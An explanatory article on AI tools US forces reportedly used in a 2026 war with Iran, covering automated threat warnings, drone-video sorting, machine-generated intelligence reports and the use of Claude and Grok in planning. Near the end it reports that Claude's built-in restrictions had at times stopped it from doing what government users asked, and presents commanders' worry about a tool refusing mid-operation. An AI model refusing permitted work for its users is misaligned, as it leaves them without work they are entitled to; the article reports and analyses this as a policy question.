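# AI systems other than Maven that US forces used in the 2026 Iran war

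## The war, Maven and the other uses of AI

The United States and Israel have been at war with Iran since 28 February 2026. American forces entered the war using artificial intelligence (AI) in many parts of their work, from picking targets to keeping aircraft in repair. Most public attention has gone to the Maven Smart System, a product of the US company Palantir that helps military staffs find, rank and assign targets, but US forces also used other AI systems. Adm. Brad Cooper, who led US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, said in a video briefing on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". Klare (2026) quotes the remark in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which is otherwise about Maven. The quoted words do not name any products.

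### The course of the war

The US military calls its campaign Operation Epic Fury. The heavy bombing lasted 38 days, and ceasefires, a naval blockade and smaller exchanges of fire have followed.

- 28 February: American and Israeli strikes across Iran killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at US bases in the region, and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz.
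- 8 April: A two-week ceasefire, which Pakistan had mediated, ended the main campaign. By the White House's count, as Klare reports, US forces had by then struck more than 13,000 targets.
- 13 April: After talks in Islamabad failed, the United States began a naval blockade of Iran. President Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April, but US forces struck Iranian military sites again on 7 May.
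- 17 June: The two countries signed a memorandum to end the war, and the United States lifted the blockade. Attacks flared up again within days, until both sides agreed on 28 June to go back to the ceasefire.
- 8 July: The ceasefire collapsed amid attacks on commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The blockade resumed on 14 July.
- 30 August: US forces attacked Iranian minelaying forces in the strait, their first strikes since July, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).
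- 2 November: Contacts between the two governments were continuing, but several days of talks between Iran and Qatari mediators had brought no breakthrough, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026).

In early December the war continued at a lower intensity than in its first weeks. Talks had stalled, the United States was enforcing its blockade, and Iran claimed control of the strait. On 29 November Central Command announced that it had destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat before the boat could lay mines, ABC News reported. Five days later the pilot of an American F-16 ejected over the strait. In a preliminary assessment quoted by ABC News, Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". A full investigation is under way.

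### What Maven does

Maven is a decision support system, software that gathers, sorts or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. It began in 2017 as a narrower project that went through drone footage using computer vision, AI that detects or labels objects in images and video. The present version first combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other reports into one picture of the battlefield, a step called data fusion. When an officer picks a target on the screen, Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to hit it and proposes a plan of attack, including the direction of approach and the munition. The officer then selects a strike package with a click. Klare takes most of this from a talk that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave on 12 March at Palantir's own conference. Since late 2024 Maven has also worked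 with Anthropic's Claude, a large language model (AI trained on text that can summarise, draft and answer questions). Together they can draw up target lists for commanders, rank the targets by type, and redraw the lists within minutes once damage reports come in. This targeting process does not include drones and boats, the defences against Iranian drones and missiles, or the software for supply, repair and office work.

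### What Lauren Kahn told NPR

On 15 March, four days after Cooper's briefing, Ayesha Rascoe of the American public broadcaster NPR interviewed Lauren Kahn, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, about how the US was using AI in the war (New Hampshire Public Radio, *How the U.S. is using AI in the war in Iran*, 2026). Kahn said that AI was in use "across the gamut". She listed technologies (language models and computer vision) and uses (decision support, data fusion, logistics, maintenance, and autonomy in systems such as drones).

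She said briefly that AI helps determine when planes need maintenance, combines information "from different sensors and shooters" and delivers it from separate systems to the people fighting, and makes drones more capable of "traveling to a location by themselves". The only product she named was Claude, which she said was in use in the conflict. She did not say which program did any of these things or how well.

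Rascoe also asked whether AI was deciding who lives and who dies. "Not at this moment, no," Kahn said. Asked how anyone could know, she pointed to how the military had integrated AI into its work, but she also worried that it was getting hard to tell "where the AI starts and where the AI stops". When Rascoe asked whether the public simply had to trust the government on this, Kahn agreed and said humans are always responsible for the use of force.

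Kahn made this informed judgement as an outside analyst, based on policy and on how the systems fit together, and did not claim to have seen strike records. Her answer is also narrow, because a person can approve a strike without checking much. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality" as officers come to rely on the machine's output, a tendency known as automation bias. The hardest case is the US cruise missile strike on a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war, which killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare calls AI's part in that strike unclear. Officials blamed human error, telling the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause.

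Cyber operations, which Kahn did not mention, accompanied the first strikes. Israel, for example, broke into BadeSaba, an Iranian prayer app with more than five million downloads, and sent its users messages urging soldiers to defect. The role of AI in that operation, or in any American one alongside it, is not public.

### Remote control, fixed routes and autonomy

Kahn's phrase about drones that travel "by themselves" covers two very different kinds of machine, those that a person steers remotely and those that software steers. Both are uncrewed systems, a term for any aircraft, boat or vehicle with nobody aboard. A drone that a unit sends to photograph a patrol boat at a pier, for example, is uncrewed whether a person or software steers it.

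Under remote control, a pilot at a distant base watches video from the drone's camera and flies the drone over a data link. If the patrol boat leaves, the pilot sees it go and turns the drone to follow.

To pre-program a route, the crew loads a set of coordinates before launch. The drone's autopilot checks its position and flies from one point to the next without anyone touching the controls. It follows the route even if its target has moved, so it may photograph a pier an hour after the patrol boat there has left.

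Autonomy means that the machine chooses its own actions in response to what it senses. The crew gives the drone a description of the patrol boat and an area to search. Software on board examines the camera's images, finds the boat two miles from the pier and steers the drone towards it without a command from anyone.

The drone needs something like modern AI only in the last case. Autopilots that follow coordinates are decades old, and a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself by flying into its target, needs only such an autopilot to fly hundreds of miles and hit a fixed building. One machine can also combine modes. For example, a boat might navigate autonomously around fishing vessels while a sailor ashore keeps sole, remote control of its gun.

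Two further terms describe a person's role in the use of force. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given step until somebody approves it. For example, a gun tracks an incoming drone but fires only when a sailor presses a button. With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself while the sailor watches and can stop it. The difference can be a few seconds and a switch setting, and outsiders can seldom see it.

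Public debate often confuses terms for autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes writers for using "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably. International forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

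### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The United States has its own definition of an autonomous weapon, in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon issued the first version on 21 November 2012 (Kahn, speaking from memory, said 2013), and the current one took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

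The directive bans no particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the new version came out, but it requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. This standard is looser than requiring a human in the loop, because a person doesn't have to approve each shot. The Pentagon must also test the weapons thoroughly. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, according to the plain-text copy in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

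Some classes of weapon are exempt from the double review, including systems that defend a base or ship against a sudden or massed attack while an operator supervises. That exemption matters in this war because Iran has fired so many drones and missiles. The Pentagon can also waive the review for urgent military need. The 2023 rewrite added a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense. After that update, the department did not say whether it had carried out any reviews, and Kahn said on air that the public still did not know how the process had worked in practice.

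The definition has a gap that matters in this war. A program that lists targets for an officer to approve does not select and engage anything by itself, so it is not an autonomous weapon, however little time the officer spends on the list. Maven and other decision support systems are therefore not subject to the double review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes to close the gap by treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system. The argument for this is that the chain can move so fast that human approval becomes meaningless. One objection is that most of the chain consists of databases, maps and message traffic, so it would be hard to decide where a weapons review should stop.

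On 5 June 2026, two months after the main campaign ended, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase that Senator Ruben Gallego's office quoted with alarm. In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. Some of Gallego's colleagues wanted to put the existing safeguards into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the annual defence bill would do so for some of the directive's testing rules and would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress.

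The 90 days ran out in early September. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, though an unpublished one may exist. In any case, the 2023 version was in force during the 38 days of heavy bombing.

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new headquarters for autonomous warfare under a four-star officer, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. The Pentagon was still setting it up on 2 December, when Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on the timetable. The headquarters came too late to play any part in the spring campaign.

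### Four questions for every system

A system's presence in a war zone is weak evidence that it mattered, and a general's praise is not much stronger evidence. Judging a system requires knowing who confirmed its use, what the AI part did, what effect anyone measured, and what would have happened without it.

The strongest evidence usually available to outsiders that US forces used an AI system is a statement from a named officer or Central Command that identifies the product and the operation. Statements from unnamed officials are weaker. Claims from the manufacturer are weaker still, because it knows the product well but has a strong incentive to exaggerate its role. The weakest evidence is inference, such as from the fact that the military bought a system before the war and sent the unit that owns it to the Gulf.

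Any weapon that people describe as "AI-enabled" also relies heavily on radar, satellite navigation, explosives and trained crews, so its success can't be credited to AI alone. If a drone follows fixed coordinates into a building, its success is evidence that cheap drones are effective, but it provides almost no evidence about AI.

There are few measurements of the AI tools' effects. Cooper said that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", but he gave no figures for speed or quality. Stanley said at the Palantir conference that Maven had replaced "eight or nine systems" that commanders used to consult. That number does not show how much time staff saved or whether Maven chose the right targets.

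Stanley's number is more useful for judging what would have happened without Maven. If Maven had failed on the first morning, American commanders would presumably have gone back to the eight or nine older systems, with more staff and longer hours, and still bombed Iran. Maven's contribution is the difference between that campaign and the one they fought. The contribution of a drone that replaced a cruise missile, or a program that did a clerk's work, should be judged the same way.

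## Intelligence tools that warned aircrews and sorted video

Some US intelligence on Iran's air defences was stored on top-secret networks that aircrews could not access in flight. On 12 May 2026 Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate subcommittee that his staff had used AI to get such intelligence to crews within seconds. The command flies for American commando units, and its aircraft include the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone flown from a ground control station.

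Senator Elissa Slotkin had asked four special operations commanders how they were currently using AI in warfare. Conley gave two examples, one about threat warnings and one about drone video. His answer is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's official transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the United States Special Operations Command* (2026).

### How a warning reached the cockpit

Conley said that on the first day of the war a small team realized that Reapers and other aircraft were at risk. The team then automated the route by which intelligence reached them:

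1. A national-level intelligence system detects a threat, such as a missile launcher, and produces a top-secret report.
2. Software that Conley called "AI bots" picks up the report without waiting for a person.
3. The bots produce a version that is only Secret.
4. That version appears in an aircraft's cockpit or a drone crew's control station, two to three seconds after the detection.

People doing the same work took 20 to 30 minutes, Conley said. He did not explain the third step, but it presumably means extracting only what a crew may see. For example, a top-secret report might name the satellite that picked up a radar signal, the Iranian unit that owns the radar and the intercepted call that helped to identify the unit. A pilot needs only the type of missile, its position and the time.

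The tool's name, supplier and type of AI are not public. If the reports arrive in a fixed format, a short conventional program could copy three fields and delete the rest, so the tool would hardly need AI. Free-text reports are harder because the software has to work out which of several places mentioned in a paragraph is the launcher's position. A language model can do this, but it makes some mistakes.

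Two details in the press coverage do not match the transcript. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, wrote that "nine crew members" used the bots, and the trade magazine HeliOps repeated the number in *AFSOC chief says AI tool a success during Epic Fury*. In the transcript, Conley speaks of a control station "for an MQ-9 crew", so "nine" is almost certainly a mishearing of the drone's name. Both articles also report that the tool was in use from the first day, but Conley said only that the team saw the danger that day. He claimed results for "the last 60 days", which began on 13 March, two weeks into the war.

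### Why intelligence moves slowly between networks

The United States classifies information as Secret if its release could cause serious damage to national security, and as Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. The two levels use separate networks, so a person or program with access to one cannot simply copy a file to the other.

An analyst who wants to pass a top-secret warning to an aircrew normally writes a less detailed version, checks that it does not reveal the source, gets approval and sends it through a controlled gateway. Somebody on the Secret side must then notice the message, work out which aircraft it concerns and contact the crew. Each step may take only a few minutes, but the message also waits between steps while people deal with other things.

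Certifying new software for classified networks can take months, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). If Conley's figure of 60 days is accurate, his team had its tool working within about two weeks. The team may have assembled it from software the Air Force had already cleared, or commanders may have accepted a risk they would have refused in peacetime.

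The 20 to 30 minutes saved could have come both from software reading faster than people do and from no longer needing a person to approve each message. The second cause may well account for more of the time. If so, a commander could have gained much of the benefit years ago by giving standing approval for short warnings and letting an ordinary program send them. Permission is still an obstacle elsewhere in the service. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reported in September that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions.

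### What the delay meant in flight

A Reaper cruises at roughly 200 knots, so it flies about 67 to 100 nautical miles during the old delay of 20 to 30 minutes, and less than 0.2 nautical miles (about 300 metres) in three seconds.

Suppose an Iranian crew switches on a launcher's radar 50 nautical miles ahead of a Reaper, and the launcher's missiles can reach 25 nautical miles. The drone will come within range in seven and a half minutes and pass overhead after 15. A warning that takes 20 minutes arrives when the drone is already 17 nautical miles past the launcher and still within its range. A warning that takes three seconds gives the Reaper's crew almost the whole seven and a half minutes to turn away.

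The advantage is much smaller if the drone is already within range when the radar comes on. A missile that flies a kilometre a second covers 25 nautical miles in about 46 seconds, and a Reaper cannot outrun it. The tool also cannot warn of a launcher that nobody has detected, such as one whose crew keeps the radar off. A fast warning adds little for fixed missile sites, because crews can learn about those before take-off. The tool would have helped most against mobile launchers that appeared some distance ahead during a flight.

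### Did it save "a lot of aircraft"?

Conley told the senators that "we have data that indicates that we have saved a lot of aircraft". Slotkin moved on to the next witness without asking what the data were, and the Air Force does not appear to have released them.

Conley's statement is good evidence that crews used the tool in the war, because he is a named commander. It is weaker evidence of how well the tool worked, because his own staff built it and he was speaking at a hearing where he also complained of more than $1 billion in budget cuts over five years. Later accounts repeat his statement but don't confirm it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, credits the tool with making crews safer, but its source is press coverage of his testimony.

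The aircraft saved by the warning tool are hard to count, because nobody can directly observe how many Iran would have shot down without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 flights received a warning and turned away, and Iran shot down ten of them. If Iran would have shot down 30 without the warnings, the tool saved 20 aircraft, and the other 970 that came home would have survived anyway.

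The best substitute would be the loss rate among similar aircraft that flew in the same areas in the same weeks without the tool, perhaps because their squadrons received it later or because it was out of order. Comparing losses before and after the tool arrived would be less convincing, because losses per flight could have fallen without it. American strikes were destroying Iranian launchers throughout March, and crews were learning which routes and altitudes to avoid. More than half of Conley's 60 days also came after the ceasefire of 8 April.

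The Air Force could instead reconstruct individual cases. For each warning, investigators would ask whether the launcher was there, whether the aircraft's planned route came within its range, and whether the crew turned because of the warning rather than a radio call or the aircraft's own sensors. They would also need to count false alarms, because a drone that turns back in response to one abandons its mission for no reason. A warning works only if the crew believes it. In tests several years ago by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at least one fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

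The known losses do not show how many aircraft the tool saved either. The Air Force lost 24 Reapers in operations related to Epic Fury, according to official figures quoted by HeliOps. Without the tool, it might have lost 25 or 50. Earlier warnings plausibly saved some aircraft, but no public evidence supports the claim that they saved "a lot".

Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, testified to the House in May that the question about AI-enabled warfare in Epic Fury was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users.

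### What can go wrong with a person on the loop

Conley said the new process put "humans on the loop instead of in the process the whole time". But a supervisor cannot read a message, check it against the original and stop it in two or three seconds, so they can only send a correction afterwards or switch the tool off.

One danger is that software can confuse the different position formats used in military reports and put a launcher in the wrong place. If a program reads 32 degrees 30 minutes north as 32.30 degrees, the error is 12 nautical miles. A crew that steers around the false position may fly closer to the real one. An experienced analyst might notice that the coordinates fall in a lake or a city centre.

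The tool may also miss a threat, for example by discarding a report as a duplicate or failing to recognize an unfamiliar launcher. Crews who have grown used to prompt warnings may then take the lack of one to mean they are safe. Under the old system, they knew their information was half an hour old and could allow for it.

The third danger is that a message reveals its source. Suppose the United States knows a launcher's position only from an intercepted phone call. A Secret message giving the exact position one minute after the call would let many more people guess that somebody was listening. Iran might guess the same without seeing the message, if drones turned away whenever a particular officer used the phone. The United States could then lose the source and the warnings it would have provided to later crews.

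The trade was probably worth making for the first two dangers. An occasional bad warning does less harm than warnings that regularly arrive after the aircraft has passed the launcher, and turning a drone around, unlike a mistaken strike, kills nobody. A leak is different because a correction cannot undo it, and the crew who benefited from the warning may never learn of the harm.

Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth had offered an opposing official view in June 2025, when he was director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps for the US military. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, he listed warning, targeting and the safety of navigation among the tasks where perhaps "a human needs to double check" a model's work. Conley's team removed that check from each warning, though it kept somebody watching. The resulting error rate, if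 anyone measured it, is not public.

### Sorting drone video

Conley's second example was about full-motion video, the continuous footage that drones send back. The military divides the work on it into processing, exploitation and dissemination. Processing turns the raw signal into viewable footage with times and positions attached. In exploitation, analysts watch the footage and record what they see. Dissemination sends the results to the people who need them.

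The work is slow because there is so much footage and many people handle it. A drone that films for 20 hours at 30 frames a second records more than two million frames, most of which show nothing of interest. Air Combat Command quotes Lt. Col. Paul Stump as calling the traditional method "a very linear process", in which one person told the plane to take a picture and another looked at it.

Conley said AI let his analysts spread information from video across the intelligence community "in seconds rather than what could take hours". He did not say which steps the software performed. In a typical system, the software marks a truck on a road, attaches its position and the time, and sends a clip to everyone who has asked for reports on that road. Without the software, an analyst would cut the clip, type a description and post both in a database, where another unit might find them hours later.

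Conley (2026) claimed much more in the written *Statement for the Record*. He described a video platform that his command had developed and several services now used, and said that it cut the time "from detection to engagement from hours to seconds". It is easy to believe that a clip can be shared in seconds, but engaging a target means deciding to attack, bringing an aircraft within range and waiting for the weapon to arrive. A missile launched from several miles away needs tens of seconds for its flight alone. The claim may hold for some part of the sequence, or for a case in which an armed drone was already overhead with permission to fire, but it is hard to credit as a general description without data.

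Conley expressly linked only the warning tool to Iran. His analysts very probably used the video tools there too, but this is an inference from his statements that his Reapers had destroyed hundreds of targets in recent operations and that both examples were "real-world". Other special operations forces had made less progress with AI. Lt. Gen. Lawrence Ferguson, who leads the Army's special operations command, told the same hearing that processing surveillance data was the first battlefield use for which his command was "really looking to employ" AI, mainly to screen out material that people did not need to see.

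The NGA has a much larger program for the same kind of work, called NGA Maven. It shares an origin with Palantir's Maven Smart System but is a separate set of computer-vision tools. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that it was available to every combatant command, including Central Command, and that the agency was using AI to sift millions of detections a day. By May 2025 the agency had formally accredited only two AI models, one of them for NGA Maven, under a pilot scheme it had announced in August 2024.

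The agency reported some results during the war in two statements, neither of which mentions Iran. Brett Markham, the agency's deputy director, told the House on 25 March that NGA Maven had more than 30,000 active users and that commands reported finding objects of interest up to 80 percent faster "in some cases" (*Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham*, 2026). He also said that automated tools did about 30 percent of basic analytic work. Lt. Gen. Michele H. Bredenkamp said on 16 April that analysts used computer vision to detect objects and sort through images rapidly (*Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, 2026).

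The 80 percent is a best-case measure of speed. It means that a search that once took ten minutes could take two, but it does not measure how many objects the software missed or mislabelled. Even if only one detection in a hundred were wrong, two million detections would include 20,000 errors. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among the program's successes improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". That does not establish whether they performed as well on Iranian targets, among smoke, decoys and damaged buildings.

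### Errors and invented answers in Air Force tests

Seck's article linked Conley's video tools to a series of Air Force experiments in which AI had made mistakes. Those experiments tested software for planning strikes and other operations, not video tools, so their error rates can't be applied to Conley's analysts. They are still useful evidence of how AI tools fail when military staff use them under pressure.

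In the second experiment, DASH-2, held near Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, software had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. It produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human teams produced three in 16 minutes. Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force gave The War Zone the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

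The article's title calls such mistakes hallucinations, the usual word for answers that an AI model invents. Claude's example is instead an omission, because the weapon existed but the software had not accounted for the weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that errors this subtle are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct. A video tool could make either kind of mistake, by reporting a crane as a rocket launcher or by correctly reporting a truck but leaving out the children beside it.

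The Air Force's own account of DASH-2 was more favourable. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reported that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Two companies' programs each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take a person 100 hours, so people could check only a small sample at that speed.

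A third experiment that autumn went better. Evaluators judged 97 percent of the best program's plans workable, compared with 48 percent of the plans people wrote, and Col. John Ohlund, who ran the project, said his team had seen no hallucinations. But Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organizers had deliberately given the human teams unfamiliar problems, and that the company behind the best program had carefully cleaned up the briefing data for its software. Wartime reports are rarely that clean. In January 2026, about seven weeks before the first strikes on Iran, Ohlund said none of the six tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

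### Intelligence reports without human hands

The bots that warned crews passed on information from existing intelligence. Software can also produce an intelligence report from start to finish. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* cites unnamed military officials who claim to have produced reports that "no human hands" have touched, with AI drawing insights from vast transcripts.

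Whitworth had used the phrase in June 2025, nearly nine months before the first strikes, when talking about products made from images and maps rather than transcripts. The NGA had begun to attach a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), to reports made by software. The label, which software also fills in, shows whether software analysed the image or only distributed the result. Breaking Defense reported that these products were circulating at the highest levels of government, though the agency would not release an example of the label.

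A simple product of this kind might work as follows. A satellite photographs an airfield, and computer vision software counts 14 fighters. Another program compares that with Monday's count of 17, puts the difference into a template sentence and sends it out. The method suits routine counting, and it lets the military use pictures that nobody would otherwise have had time to examine. Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that the military used to have data it "couldn't use because it didn't have the capacity to analyze it". But no analyst reviews the count before it goes out, so the software could count plywood decoys as fighters without anyone noticing.

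Whitworth said the label let commanders, the defence secretary and the president ask further questions about what they were reading. The label is a sensible precaution, but it moves the work of checking from an analyst who knows the imagery to a reader who probably has less time and may not have the original picture. The label can also disappear if somebody copies the sentence into a briefing.

Bredenkamp, who took over the agency in November 2025, has emphasized the human role more. In May 2026 she said that people would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). Her wording does not rule out fully automatic reports on less important matters. Central Command may well have received such reports during the war, but no named official appears to have confirmed this.

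## Claude and Grok in military planning

US officials have acknowledged that American forces used the language models Claude, made by Anthropic, and Grok, made by xAI, in the war with Iran. Both ran inside Maven. There is good evidence that the military used them, but much less about what they did. The government's boldest claim is that Grok helped US forces attack 2,000 targets in four days, but the military had probably not yet begun to use Grok on classified networks at that time.

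### What a language model adds to a planning staff

A large headquarters plans air strikes in stages. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists six of them, following an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources. They also keep "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
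3. A specialist called a weaponeer matches the targets with available munitions.
4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff write the orders that send units to their targets.

Much of what passes from one stage to the next is text, such as intelligence reports, legal advice and orders. Language models can work with both text and tables, while conventional software handles tables well but struggles with free-form writing.

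In a typical system, an officer types a question, such as which Iranian missile units have moved since yesterday. Search software finds the relevant reports and adds them to the question. The model then generates an answer one word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. The officer checks the answer against the reports and corrects any errors before anyone relies on it.

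The answer may be a summary, a draft or a ranked list of options, and some of these are easier to check than others. An officer who has written a hundred orders will quickly spot a mistake in a draft order. A summary is harder to check. If a model condenses 200 two-page overnight reports into one page, the officer can look up any statement on that page, but finding what the model left out requires reading all 400 pages, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. At two minutes a page, that takes more than 13 hours.

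Ranked options have the same weakness. If a model lists five ways to attack an air base, with reasons for ranking the first one highest, the officer can test those reasons but may never think of a better sixth way.

Language models do a different job from the computer vision in Maven. Vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around each one on the user's screen, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. A language model would be used afterwards, for example when the user asks which of the boxed launchers are near a hospital and which aircraft could reach them within the hour.

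### What is known about Claude's part

Five days before the war, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that Claude had until then been the only model available on the systems the military uses for its most sensitive intelligence work and operations. So if staffs used a language model on secret plans for the opening strikes, it was almost certainly Claude.

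The government admitted in March that its forces were still using Claude in the war, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. Most accounts of Claude's tasks come from unnamed sources. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), reported that Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Olson places this work during the strikes, while the Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, cites the same newspaper but places it in the days before them. Staffs may well have used Claude in both periods, but the timing matters because planners have time to question a battle simulation a week before a war and not while aircraft are in the air.

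OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reports that two more unnamed sources confirmed that US forces had used Claude in the opening weekend and were still using it. The Pentagon had not explained how they used it. It also did not answer the *Washington Post*'s questions about Maven's role in the war, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*. The *Post* cited earlier public statements that the military uses Maven, which contains Claude, to suggest targets, track logistics and summarize intelligence from the field. Those statements describe Maven as a whole, so they don't show which of these jobs Claude did.

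"Target identification" is the vaguest and most serious of the reported tasks. It could mean spotting a launcher in a photograph, which is normally a job for computer vision. It could also mean searching a database for every launcher that meets a commander's criteria, or recommending which launcher to strike. Defense One, relying on Joshi, reports that Claude helps Maven's other modules and models work together, as a sophisticated interface that simplifies the operator's job, and does not directly recommend targets.

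According to other accounts, Claude and Maven rank targets together. Both descriptions could be true if Claude sorts a list that other parts of Maven supply, but "interface" would then understate Claude's role. If, for example, the list had 300 targets and staff had time to examine only 50 before the next wave of aircraft left, whoever or whatever ranked the targets would have a large influence on what gets bombed, even though people approve every strike.

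### How much Maven needed Claude

Defense One describes Claude as an optional add-on to Maven. Maven's tools for fusing data and assessing bomb damage are older than any large language model, and Palantir's platform gave users access to some AI models before Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks.

Figures from CSET, the Georgetown center where Kahn works, support this. Several years ago, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Maven did not include Claude until late 2024, so most of that saving probably came earlier. The Marine Corps also planned to keep using Maven without Claude, as Col. Arlon Smith, who directs a Marine project on command systems, confirmed to Rozouvan and Barton on 20 March in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

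Defence officials told Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and Olson wrote that the work would take months. This is the best argument that Claude mattered more, but the difficulty of replacing any program, even payroll software, mostly depends on how many other programs connect to it and how long the replacement takes to certify.

Losing Claude would probably have mattered less in the opening days, when planners were working through lists made before the war, than later, when they had to react to new reports. Nobody has published a measurement of the difference.

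### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. It insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Axios reported that the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make Claude available for "all lawful purposes" and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused.

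Neither limit would have prevented the uses reported in Iran. Central Command was studying a foreign country, and CSET quotes Cooper as saying on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". If that is accurate, Claude was part of a decision support system rather than an autonomous weapon.

Hours before the first strikes, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but Central Command used it anyway. Removing it from Maven that night would have meant changing the planning software during the largest American air campaign in years, and no other language model was ready to replace it.

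The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Two courts have since reached different conclusions about it:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in Northern California, ruled against the government. She found its action to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her order still lets the Pentagon stop using Claude and choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains.
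- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one in a separate case, under a 2018 law on supply chain security.

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the court's reasons for upholding the label. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and more than once these had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation that was then under way. The operation may have been the Iran campaign or the earlier raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, in which US forces also used Claude.

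Commanders have good reason to worry that a planning tool might refuse a request halfway through an operation. Every commercial model carries this risk, because all of them decline some requests and their makers can change them. The Pentagon could have reduced the risk by keeping a second model ready, but it did not have one in February.

By 14 October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A week later 17 former officials from both parties backed the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). As of early December, no decision appears to be public.

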